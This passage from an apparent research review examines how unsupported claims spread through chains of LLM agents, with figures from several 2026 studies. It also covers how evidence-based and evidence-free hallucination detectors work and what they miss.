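The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. The outlets' names had a large effect. Llama, for example, accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, the rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, and it accepted none of the claims when told in the note that the reports shared a source. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, and still accepted 36% when told in a note that these were rewrites of a single story.

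All four models are small or old, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones. The result for different wordings is still worrying for agent systems, because agents reword almost everything they pass on. Three agents that read the same mistaken web page will produce three differently worded notes, and matching the text won't reveal their common origin. Metales and colleagues' copy detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a model had reworded. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that three agents sharing a model family, a search corpus or an earlier text may provide much less independent evidence than their three messages appear to.

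### Following a claim through five agents

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) followed unsupported claims through a chain of five agents. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and were labeled "not enough info", meaning that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. In the basic version, each agent saw only the previous agent's text and had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next agent. No agent received new evidence.

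The agents ran on five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Granite 3.3. Some chains used one model in all five positions, while the mixed chain always used the five models in the order listed. Cao and Dou ran every claim three times in each arrangement.

A classifier compared each output with the original claim by estimating, in both directions, whether one text follows from the other. If each follows from the other, the output is equivalent to the original. If the original follows from the output but not the reverse, the agents have expanded the claim, and in the opposite case they have contracted it. An output can also contradict the original or drift away from it altogether.

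In a second version of the experiment, each agent received a structured provenance record containing the claim, its status as unsupported, its source, any evidence and its history in the chain. Each agent had to return a record in the same format.

| Output of the fifth agent | One model, text only | Mixed models, text only | One model, provenance | Mixed models, provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
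| Equivalent to the original claim | 62.7% | 31.3% | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 14.7% | 28.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Contracted | 3.9% | 6.7% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted | 11.4% | 20.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Drifted or lost | 7.4% | 12.3% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Unsupported additions, as a share of all details | 31% | 59% | 2% | 3% |

Equivalent and expanded outputs both contain the whole original claim, and together they make up 77% of the final outputs with one model and 60% in the mixed chain. A low share of equivalent outputs therefore doesn't mean that the agents corrected the unsupported claims, since they had no evidence to replace them with. The agents also added details of their own. By the end of the mixed chain, more than half of the details had no support in either the original claim or any evidence.

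When every agent used the same model, most of the change came at the first agent. The share of equivalent outputs fell to 74.7% there, then by another 12 points over the next four agents. In the mixed chain, the share was still 79.3% after the third agent, then fell to 41.6% when Mistral took over. Mistral was also by far the worst at preserving the provenance records, so the model itself may largely explain the drop. But Cao and Dou tested only one mixed order, which they note can't separate the effect of a model from the effect of its position. The result therefore doesn't show that mixing models is harmful in general.

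The models are also much weaker than those that run most commercial agents. The word "verified" in the prompt is an odd choice because the agents had no way to verify claims. It may have encouraged them to fill in or "correct" details from memory, and it falsely implies to readers of a summary that somebody checked the claims.

Attaching provenance kept 97% of the claims intact and stopped the agents from embellishing them, but it didn't remove any unsupported claims. Cao and Dou say that their framework neither verifies claims nor blocks them. An unsupported claim still reaches the end, now labeled as unsupported, and the label is useful only if something downstream acts on it. The structured record may also have helped simply by making the task more like copying a field than writing. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the provenance itself.

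### A chain that corrects itself

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), a study from earlier in the year, suggests the opposite. It tested 500 chains of agents on ten topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Half of the chains had two agents and half had three. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

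The researchers broke each answer into claims and scored every claim from 0 to 1, combining its similarity to a set of reference facts with a judge model's verdict. Lower scores mean less hallucination. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also matched claims between consecutive answers to track what happened to each one.

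| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Hallucination preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Hallucination amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Overcorrected | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Agents corrected or weakened a claim in 54.6% of these transitions and amplified a hallucination in 7.3%. The share of hallucinations passed on unchanged fell from 24.7% at the first handoff to 17.9% at the second.

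Some of the improvement came from later agents removing claims. Deleted and overcorrected claims make up 15.2% of transitions. An overcorrected claim is one that was factual until a later agent distorted it, removed it or left it without support. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, so an answer can contain fewer hallucinations and still be slightly less accurate.

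Part of the fall in the score may also reflect which model wrote last. In the main runs, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents and Llama's equals the average for third agents, so the models evidently always worked in the same order. Jamshidi and colleagues separately compared all six possible orders. The final scores ranged from 0.263 to 0.338, all better than a single agent's 0.417, but the two orders that ended with GPT-5.3 did worst. They report that later rewriting increased hallucination in one order that began with Llama. They give results only for chains of two and three agents, although their design also includes chains of five and seven.

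### Why both results can hold

The two experiments gave their agents very different chances to correct errors. Jamshidi and colleagues used fairly capable models on textbook subjects, so a later agent often knew the correct fact and could supply it. That agent also saw the original question and was asked to improve the answer. Cao and Dou gave small models a single claim that the evidence couldn't settle, hid everything except the previous summary, and asked for another summary, so their agents had very little to check the claim against.

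The measurements also differ, since Cao and Dou measured distance from the original claim and Jamshidi and colleagues measured agreement with reference facts. If a later agent replaced a false unsupported claim with the truth, Cao and Dou's classifier would label the new version a contradiction, while Jamshidi and colleagues would count it as a correction. Some of the contradictions in the mixed chain may well have been improvements of this kind.

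Neither setup closely resembles an agent researching an obscure company or a recent event. Even a strong model often can't answer such questions from its training data, and the evidence may be in a document that only an earlier step opened. For this kind of work, access to that document probably matters more than the number of agents that reread the text.

### The arithmetic of growth and recovery

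A simple calculation shows how much depends on recovery. The numbers in it are an illustration, not measurements of any real agent.

Suppose that each step has a probability p of introducing an error into a trajectory that was sound until then, and that no step ever repairs one. The probability of at least one error after n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and ten steps, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

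Now suppose that each step also repairs an existing error with probability r. If a share x of trajectories is in error before a step, the share in error afterwards is

x(1 − r) + (1 − x)p

The first term counts the errors that survive the step, and the second counts the new ones. The share stops changing when repairs and new errors balance, so that xr = (1 − x)p, which gives

x = p ÷ (p + r)

With p = 5% and r = 20%, the share in error tends to 5 ÷ 25, or 20%.

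| Steps | In error, no recovery | In error, 20% chance of repair per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

If errors are never repaired, almost every long trajectory ends up containing one. With even a modest rate of repair, the share of trajectories containing an error grows for about ten steps and then levels off. Repair doesn't change how often errors first occur, so after ten steps 40% of trajectories have contained an error at some point, but only 19% still contain one.

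Jamshidi and colleagues use an equation of the same form for their hallucination score. Each score equals the previous one multiplied by a constant α, plus a fixed amount δ. If α is between −1 and 1, the average score settles at δ ÷ (1 − α). Setting α = 1 − p − r and δ = p gives the limit above. They leave estimating α and δ from data to future work.

The calculation assumes that p and r are the same at every step, regardless of what happened before. It also treats a trajectory as either sound or in error, and assumes that every repair is complete. These assumptions are doubtful in practice. One error makes others more likely (snowballing), so a step may repair one and leave the rest. The repair rate is also likely to fall as a claim moves away from its source and loses its hedges, and Singh and Pawar found that errors became harder to detect with each handoff. If r is 10% instead of 20%,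 the limit rises from 20% to 33%, and if r is 5%, it rises to 50%.

The formula also does not include how many later claims depend on an error. For example, if the writer corrected Boeing's cost figure in the draft, the draft would still contain the 8.3% rise that the analyst had calculated from the wrong figure.

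## How do detectors that compare a claim with evidence work, and what do they miss?

An agent can repair an unsupported claim only if the claim is detected. The detectors in this section, unlike the reviewer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, have evidence to check each claim against, such as a cited page, a company filing, a scientific paper or search results. They flag the claims that the evidence doesn't establish.

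### From a sentence to a verdict

The usual procedure goes back to FActScore (2023), which, as Cao and Dou describe it, divides a long answer into atomic facts and measures the share that a reliable source supports. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies. SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, gets its evidence from web searches instead of a fixed source.

An error in a report quoted by *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, shows how the procedure works and where it can fail. According to the report, in February 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation. The report cites the CMA's page on the case, but the timetable on that page dates the decision and the closure to 3 November.

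The detector first splits the sentence into claims: the CMA accepted commitments from Amazon, it closed its investigation, and both events happened in February 2024. If the splitter drops the date, the two remaining claims are true and the detector never checks the wrong date. Some splitters omit claims by design. The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) tells a model to skip most claims that something is absent or untrue, and to aim for one to five claims per conversation turn. Splitting too little also causes misses. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the detector tended to accept an unsplit multi-part statement when the evidence supported only some of its parts.

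Next, the detector adds missing context to each claim so that it stands alone, a step that *DecMetrics* (2025) calls decontextualization. Without that context, "the CMA closed its investigation" matches any investigation the CMA has ever closed. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that aggressive splitting can remove context, and that a passage may support a fragment even though a condition elsewhere defeats the full claim.

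The detector then needs the right passage. The cited page may be long, so many systems search it and give the detector only the best matches. Lin and colleagues used a keyword search to select passages for many of the detectors they tested on peer reviews, and they suspect that the search sometimes left out evidence the detectors needed. In the Amazon case, a search might return the page's introduction without the timetable. The detector would then have evidence for the commitments and the closure, but not for the date. A web search can also return an old page that supports a claim that is no longer true.

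The comparison usually ends in one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or insufficient evidence. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that conflicts with the claim. The February date is refuted if the evidence includes the timetable. Otherwise, the correct verdict is "insufficient evidence", but a careless judge may accept the date because everything else on the page fits.

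Finally, the detector combines its verdicts. A FActScore-style score is the share of claims that are supported, so two out of three gives 67%, and one wrong date in a long report would barely lower the score. The judge's instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) are stricter and count a whole compound claim as refuted if a passage contradicts any part of it. If the passage gives a measurement for a different year, the instructions leave the claim open, neither supported nor refuted, so a gate that stops only refuted claims would let it through.

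*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes conflicting results on whether splitting a claim into parts helps overall, and points out that a mistake in splitting, or in the verdict on one part, can make the verdict on the whole claim wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed for when splitting preserves truth. Verdicts also vary between runs. When *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) repeated its original requests, 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed, although overall rates moved by no more than four points.

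### Silence is harder to detect than contradiction

Detectors are better at catching claims that the evidence contradicts than claims that it never mentions. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven language models on claims about court decisions. GLM-4.7, the best of the seven at rejecting claims that a decision contradicted, wrongly accepted 1.2% of them, but it accepted 9.6% of the claims that were absent from the decision.

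In one test in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of AI judges with a reference text accepted all 300 correct claims, but also 42 of 300 corrupted ones (14%). The reference didn't cover the added falsehoods, so it didn't contradict them. A panel without any reference text rejected many of the claims that this panel accepted. The judges with the reference were in effect checking whether each claim was consistent with it, but a detector has to check whether the evidence establishes the claim.

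This weakness matters because invented details often go beyond the evidence without contradicting it. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examined systems that answer legal questions from retrieved texts. In some of these systems, most hallucinated claims were unsupported rather than contradicted. A test built by swapping names and numbers in true sentences contains mostly contradictions, so it may understate how much a detector would miss in real use.

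### Matching numbers and references

Some checks, such as testing whether a cited page exists, need no language model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) stresses that whether a page exists is a separate question from whether it supports the claim. An existence check alone would pass the Amazon report's false claim, because the CMA page it cites is real. It would flag a true claim in another report in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, which correctly gave $35 billion as the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys but cited a page that apparently never existed.

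Formal methods can be very reliable on arithmetic. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data and passes them to a solver, a program that tests whether a set of mathematical statements can all be true. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

Simpler number matching does less well. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used 29,320 claims to test a checker that they sell. One of its rules, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Rounding may be part of the reason. A judge model in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) often marked claims false because of rounding alone until the researchers changed its prompt.

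Many errors in financial writing involve something other than a wrong figure. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) recorded how a verifier found false claims in memos by four AI agents. Matching figures to an official database found 75% of the false claims detected in Codex's memos, but only 34% to 38% of those detected in memos by Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. For those three agents, looking up the source text found nearly all the rest.

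The detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* is also a set of fixed rules that look for three kinds of invented content in summaries of company reports. Two people labeled a sample of its cases.

| Kind of error | Example | Missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 13.0% |
| Ungrounded magnitude: no currency | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 3.8% |
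| Implicit claim: no figure | "maintained stable debt levels" | 16 of 35 (45.7%) | 12.0% |

The word-matching rule can miss implicit errors because it accepts such a claim if its key word appears anywhere in the source. For example, it accepts "debt remained stable" even if the source describes only profit margins as stable.

The 46.6% miss rate is harder to interpret. Of those 34 misses, 32 came from source texts with no absolute amounts. On such texts, the two main finance-tuned models invented a currency amount in at least 90% of their summaries, so the detector probably flagged many of the same summaries for an overt error. The annotators disagreed about whether "3.3 billion" inside "USD 3.3 billion" should count as a second error. All three miss rates exclude cases on which the annotators disagreed (8, 24 and 40 respectively). These cases are likely to be harder, so the true rates may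 be higher.

### Models that judge support

Three kinds of model can judge whether a passage supports a claim even when the two are worded differently. An entailment classifier is a fairly small model that decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Grounding models specialize in checking a claim against a document, and developers often train them on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. General models such as GPT or Claude can act as judges with only a prompt.

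Lin and colleagues' HalluPeer compares all three on the same material. A language model inserted errors into sentences from real peer reviews of machine-learning papers, and the detectors had to find them. The false-alarm rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Detector | Kind | Planted errors missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
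| True-NLI | Entailment classifier | 48% | about 45% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Grounding model | 37% | about 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model with a prompt | 27% | about 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | General model, fine-tuned for this task | 11% | about 3% |

True-NLI did little better than chance. Lin and colleagues explain that checking a review can require connecting several sections of a long technical paper, and these smaller detectors weren't trained on material like that. The fine-tuned Qwen model had an advantage because it was trained on errors planted by the same method.

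The authentic reviews discussed earlier are a better test, although only 20 of them contained a hallucination. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% of those and flagged 0.3% of the sound reviews. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught all 20 but flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews. Fine-tuning improved both of Qwen's rates, even though it used only planted errors from another conference. Before that, the model missed one hallucination and flagged 29.5% of the sound reviews. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model without special training, also caught all 20 but flagged 33.0% of the sound reviews.

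The miss rates are very uncertain because there were so few hallucinations. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's miss rate is about 5% to 36%, and the fine-tuned model's true miss rate could be as high as 16%. The false-alarm rates are much more certain because they are based on 1,141 reviews. When the researchers ran the fine-tuned model on a larger set of reviews, experts inspected 200 of its flags and confirmed only 11.

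A detector's miss rate can also vary greatly between kinds of text. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested HHEM 2.1 on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot for Indian consumer law. The detector missed only 1.7% of hallucinations, compared with 37% of the planted errors in peer reviews. But nearly three-quarters of its flags were wrong, and flagging so much text makes it easier to achieve a low miss rate. According to the researchers, detectors of this type mistook the chatbot's suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks for hallucinations.

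### Miss rates of recent models

The main public benchmark for this task is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 sets of claims that people labeled as supported or unsupported by a given document. The documents include news articles, meeting transcripts and Wikipedia sources. The benchmark's leaderboard ranks detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject.

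*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. The test set has 495 claims, 198 of them unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson ran the whole test set through their checker, which splits each claim into parts and combines verdicts from two decision models and a frontier model, all unnamed. They also scored each of the three models alone.

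| Detector | Study | Unsupported claims missed | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | Do Rosario and Atef | 14.1% | 27% |
| Jev | Do Rosario and Atef | 23.2% | 18% |
| Frontier model alone | Hobbs and Hinson (sample of 2,992) | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| GauntletScore, all three combined | Hobbs and Hinson | 22.8% | 18.1% |
| Decision model A alone | Hobbs and Hinson | 33.4% | 10.9% |
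| Decision model B alone | Hobbs and Hinson | 33.7% | 11.6% |

The two studies used different parts of the benchmark. Hobbs and Hinson averaged over the 11 datasets, while do Rosario and Atef pooled their claims, so their rates aren't directly comparable. A vendor, CustomGPT.ai, employs do Rosario and Atef, although Jev comes from another company.

Within each study, detectors that missed fewer unsupported claims also raised more false alarms. Jev and GPT-6 Astra differ by only 0.6 points in balanced accuracy, but Jev missed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra missed 28. Jev costs less than 1% as much to run, so a buyer who compared only balanced accuracy and price would probably choose it and let through many more unsupported claims. With higher reasoning effort, Astra caught only two more. The two systems missed 24 of the same claims, so using both wouldn't catch those.

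GauntletScore's miss rate ranges from 7% on claims with Wikipedia citations to 42% on summaries of full-length news articles. An unsupported news summary is typically wrong in only one detail, which tends to be missed when the whole summary gets a single verdict. Decision model A, which judged each summary whole, missed 36 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore missed 24. An error analysis by AI agents found that about half of the news claims that only GauntletScore got right depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time, which is some evidence that splitting helps on long texts. This stricter checking also led GauntletScore to reject 29% of the supported Wikipedia claims, compared with 12% for decision model A.

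Legal citations can be even harder to check. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort missed 40% of bad citations in one collection and 18% in another, with false-alarm rates of 13% and 14%. Across the models and both collections, recall was 16 to 63 percentage points lower on the hard cases than on the easy ones. The paper concludes that models struggle to check whether a case supports the specific proposition a lawyer cites it for. A prompt built around the cited page helped on the hard cases but raised false-alarm rates by 1 to 25 points.

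### A second pass can add misses

Sensitive detectors produce so many false alarms that some developers add a stricter second check. Ren (2026) did this in *MAM-AI* when evaluating an offline assistant that answers nurse-midwives' questions in Zanzibar from 87 clinical guideline documents. To compare models for the assistant, Ren gave each one up to three highly relevant guideline passages per question and checked 2,989 answers from each combination of model and prompt.

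Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, first checked every answer. Only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, partly because it also flagged answers that were incomplete or declined to help. GPT-5 then sorted the flagged answers into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. For the model and prompt that Ren deployed, 99 answers, or 3.3%, met that definition.

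This design reduces false alarms but can't reduce misses. GPT-5 never sees an answer that Lynx passed, so it can't recover anything Lynx missed, and it adds a miss whenever it wrongly dismisses a correct flag. If the first pass catches a share r₁ of hallucinations and the second confirms a share r₂ of those, the combined miss rate is

1 − r₁r₂

If r₁ = 95% and r₂ = 90%, the miss rate rises from 5% after the first pass to 14.5% after the second. The sorting step in MAM-AI could well cause such losses because it assigns each answer one primary cause. An answer that mainly leaves something out but also contains an invented detail may count only as an omission.

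Ren also had GPT-5 reread 50 of the answers Lynx had accepted for each combination of model and prompt. Extrapolating from that sample raises the deployed system's hallucination rate from 3.3% to 23.1%. If that estimate is right, the two passes missed about 86% of the answers with hallucinations. For Qwen3.5-397B, the most verbose model, one of its rates rises from 1.0% to 96.0%.

Ren regards the higher figures as unreliable because GPT-5 counted medically sound elaboration as unsupported if the three passages didn't contain it, so the estimate rose with the length of the answer. That is a reasonable argument against treating the 96.0% as a measure of medical error. But such elaboration still fits Ren's own definition of an unsupported addition, and the sample is the only check on what Lynx didn't flag. The 3.3% is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often the assistant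 goes beyond its sources.

Anaokar and colleagues' own detector uses a similar filter. A model lists possible hallucinations and scores their severity from 1 to 5, and the system drops any that score below 4. About 54% of the remaining flags were correct, nearly twice HHEM's share, but the miss rate was 5.7% with GPT-4o mini and 19.4% with Llama 3.1. Annotators started from this detector's output and added the hallucinations they thought it had missed. If they overlooked any, the real miss rates are higher.

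A second model can catch some of the unsupported claims that the first one missed if it also checks claims that the first one passed. In a simulation by do Rosario and Atef, a system accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. The system missed 19.2% of unsupported claims, a lower share than Jev alone. It missed more than Astra alone because Astra never received the unsupported claims that Jev had confidently accepted.

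### When the evidence is wrong

The detectors described so far assume that the evidence is correct, so even when they work correctly, they will pass a report that accurately repeats a false web page. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that misleading documents can lead research agents to false conclusions. Under one of the paper's prompts, a judge must also check the source by searching the web for confirmation of the document's central claim, and must not trust a web address just because it looks plausible. This can help only if the confirming pages are independent, and Metales and colleagues' experiment showed that models readily accept several versions of the same story as confirmation.

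Flawed sources can cause false alarms too. Ren traced 16 of the supposed hallucinations to contradictions within the guidelines. Lin and colleagues' detector sometimes flagged a review for faithfully reporting an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. Even an accurate source isn't always enough to judge a claim, because, as *SoK* notes, a claim can be logically sound and still lead readers to infer something false.

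In agent work, the evidence used to check a claim may be text that another agent wrote a few minutes earlier. Hirsch and colleagues asked people to judge sentences from research reports against a planning agent's plan, which usually had no citations, the researcher agents' notes, and a list of web pages that the agents had checked. This evidence was a sensible choice for finding out which agent had introduced an error, but it would be a weak safeguard for readers. A sentence in the final report can match a researcher's note exactly even if the researcher made the note up, as AI-Q's researcher often did.

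To catch such an error, a detector has to trace the claim back to a document from outside the pipeline, such as the filing that gives Boeing's true costs.

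## How do detectors that use no outside evidence work, and what do they miss?

Checking claims against an outside document is often impractical. Agents may pass on only text, as in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, and looking up every claim in a long report can be slow and expensive. Some detectors therefore rely entirely on language models. They compare a model's repeated answers to the same question, read its internal activity, or ask a model whether a claim is plausible.

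Detectors that use no outside evidence estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong, mostly from signs that a model is uncertain. They are useful against guesses, but much less useful against errors that a model makes with confidence. They also can't tell whether evidence supports a claim, because they have no evidence to check it against.

### Comparing repeated answers

A language model picks its words partly at random, so asking it the same question twice can produce two different answers. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this variation to detect invented details, reasoning that a model's answers should agree on facts it has learned but vary on details it makes up. Their method generates 20 more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer.

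They tried five kinds of comparison. The best one asks a language model whether a new answer supports the sentence, and records x = 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else. The score of a sentence is the average over N new answers:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

If 14 of the 20 new answers fail to support a sentence and the rest support it, its score is 0.7.

Manakul and colleagues tested their detector on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which people judged 73% of the sentences inaccurate. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where random flagging would score 73 out of 100. The best version of the detector scored 93. On a harder test, finding serious errors in passages that weren't wholly invented, it scored 53, while random flagging would score 30. Comparing the sentences with the opening of the real Wikipedia article, instead of with the model's other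 answers, raised the score to 65. Outside evidence therefore made a clear difference when passages mixed true and false statements, as agents' reports usually do.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

A model can also give the same answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a measure that ignores such differences. Their method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if an entailment classifier judges that each follows from the other, given the question. The semantic entropy is then

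SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the groups c, and p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the model's probabilities aren't available, a detector can use each group's share of the samples instead.

| Answers to "What is the capital of France?" | Probability of each meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 50%, "Rome" 40%, "London" 10% | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 |
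| "Paris" 50%, "It's Paris" 40%, "London" 10% | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |
| "Rome" 100% | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are Kuhn and colleagues' example. Without grouping, the second row would also score 0.94, although the model is nearly sure of its answer. The third row is an invented case that shows the method's weakness, since a model that always answers "Rome" gets the best possible score.

Grouping can also cause misses, because if the classifier wrongly merges two different answers, the disagreement between them disappears. When Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier by hand, it was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model that sometimes names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. The two names differ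 by one letter, which a classifier could easily overlook.

The same paper limits its claims about semantic entropy to detecting "confabulations", which it defines as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It treats consistent errors separately, including common misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

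### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how poorly detectors catch errors that a model repeats when asked again. They asked four open models trivia and science questions, and sampled 15 more answers whenever a model was wrong. If all 15 meant the same as the original answer, they called the error self-consistent. They then tested how well detectors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers.

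Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Scores below chance (0.5) are plausible because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy while some correct answers vary a little, so the errors can look more reliable than the correct answers.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this pattern holds for current models, which are much stronger, repeated sampling would catch a smaller share of their errors.

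A second model can help, because models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But these models answered from memory, whereas agents often share sources.

Results also vary widely between benchmarks. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUC of 0.60 and the best approximation of SelfCheckGPT had 0.58, both only slightly better than chance. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other measures, such as how stable an answer is under paraphrase, reached 0.82 in its best run.

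### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the model is making something up. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details while a model is still writing. Their simplest probe computes

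p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score of any token in it, because the error may be in a single token, such as the last digits of "born in 2002".

The probe uses no outside evidence when it runs, but the labels used to train it came from web searches. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the searches and marked details in the models' answers as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. For a stronger version of the probe, they also trained adapters, which are small additions to the model itself.

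The table shows the share of hallucinated details in Llama 3.3 70B's answers that each method missed at a 10% false-alarm rate. For mathematics, it shows the share of wrong answers missed.

| Material | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 61% | 35% | 28% |
| Long medical answers | 74% | 35% | 29% |
| Short trivia answers | 45% | 14% | 5% |
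| Mathematics | 60% | 31% | 35% |

The probes clearly did better than semantic entropy, even on the medical and mathematical questions, which came from datasets that the researchers hadn't used for training. The trivia figures look better than they should because the researchers kept only questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The figures for long answers are less certain because the labels contain errors. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labeling procedure missed 19% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The miss rates for long answers therefore don't count hallucinations that the procedure missed.

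Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for practical use. In one trial, they had Llama 3.3 70B abstain from a question whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

A probe needs access to a model's activations, so most users can't run one on a commercial model. Obeso and colleagues tested a partial workaround, in which they fed text from one open model into another and applied the second model's probe. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was applied to its own model's text. A developer could therefore check a commercial model's output with an open model, though this requires an extra pass over the text. However, the probes did worse on text from larger models, and the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters.

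Probes can also do worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Probes trained and tested on the same set did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86. Adding a second model's activations raised that AUC to 0.81 to 0.93.

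Some errors contain no invented name for the method to flag. For example, a sentence can name a real scientist and a real academy but wrongly state that the academy elected the scientist. Obeso and colleagues also didn't train their probes to find text that contradicts a document the model has been given. This is a serious limitation for agents, which mostly report what documents contain.

### Asking a model whether a claim is plausible

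The simplest detector is a model prompted to judge whether a claim is true. Without sources, it has to rely on what it learned in training. In the Boeing example, it would probably reject costs of $712 billion as absurd. But $71.2 billion is plausible for a company whose real costs were $63.1 billion, so the model would have to recall the true number to catch the error.

Models get worse at judging their own answers as the text gets longer. When Obeso and colleagues tested two Llama models, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long ones. Training the models for the task helped only marginally. Models also do worse on self-consistent errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, asking a model whether its own answer was true had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

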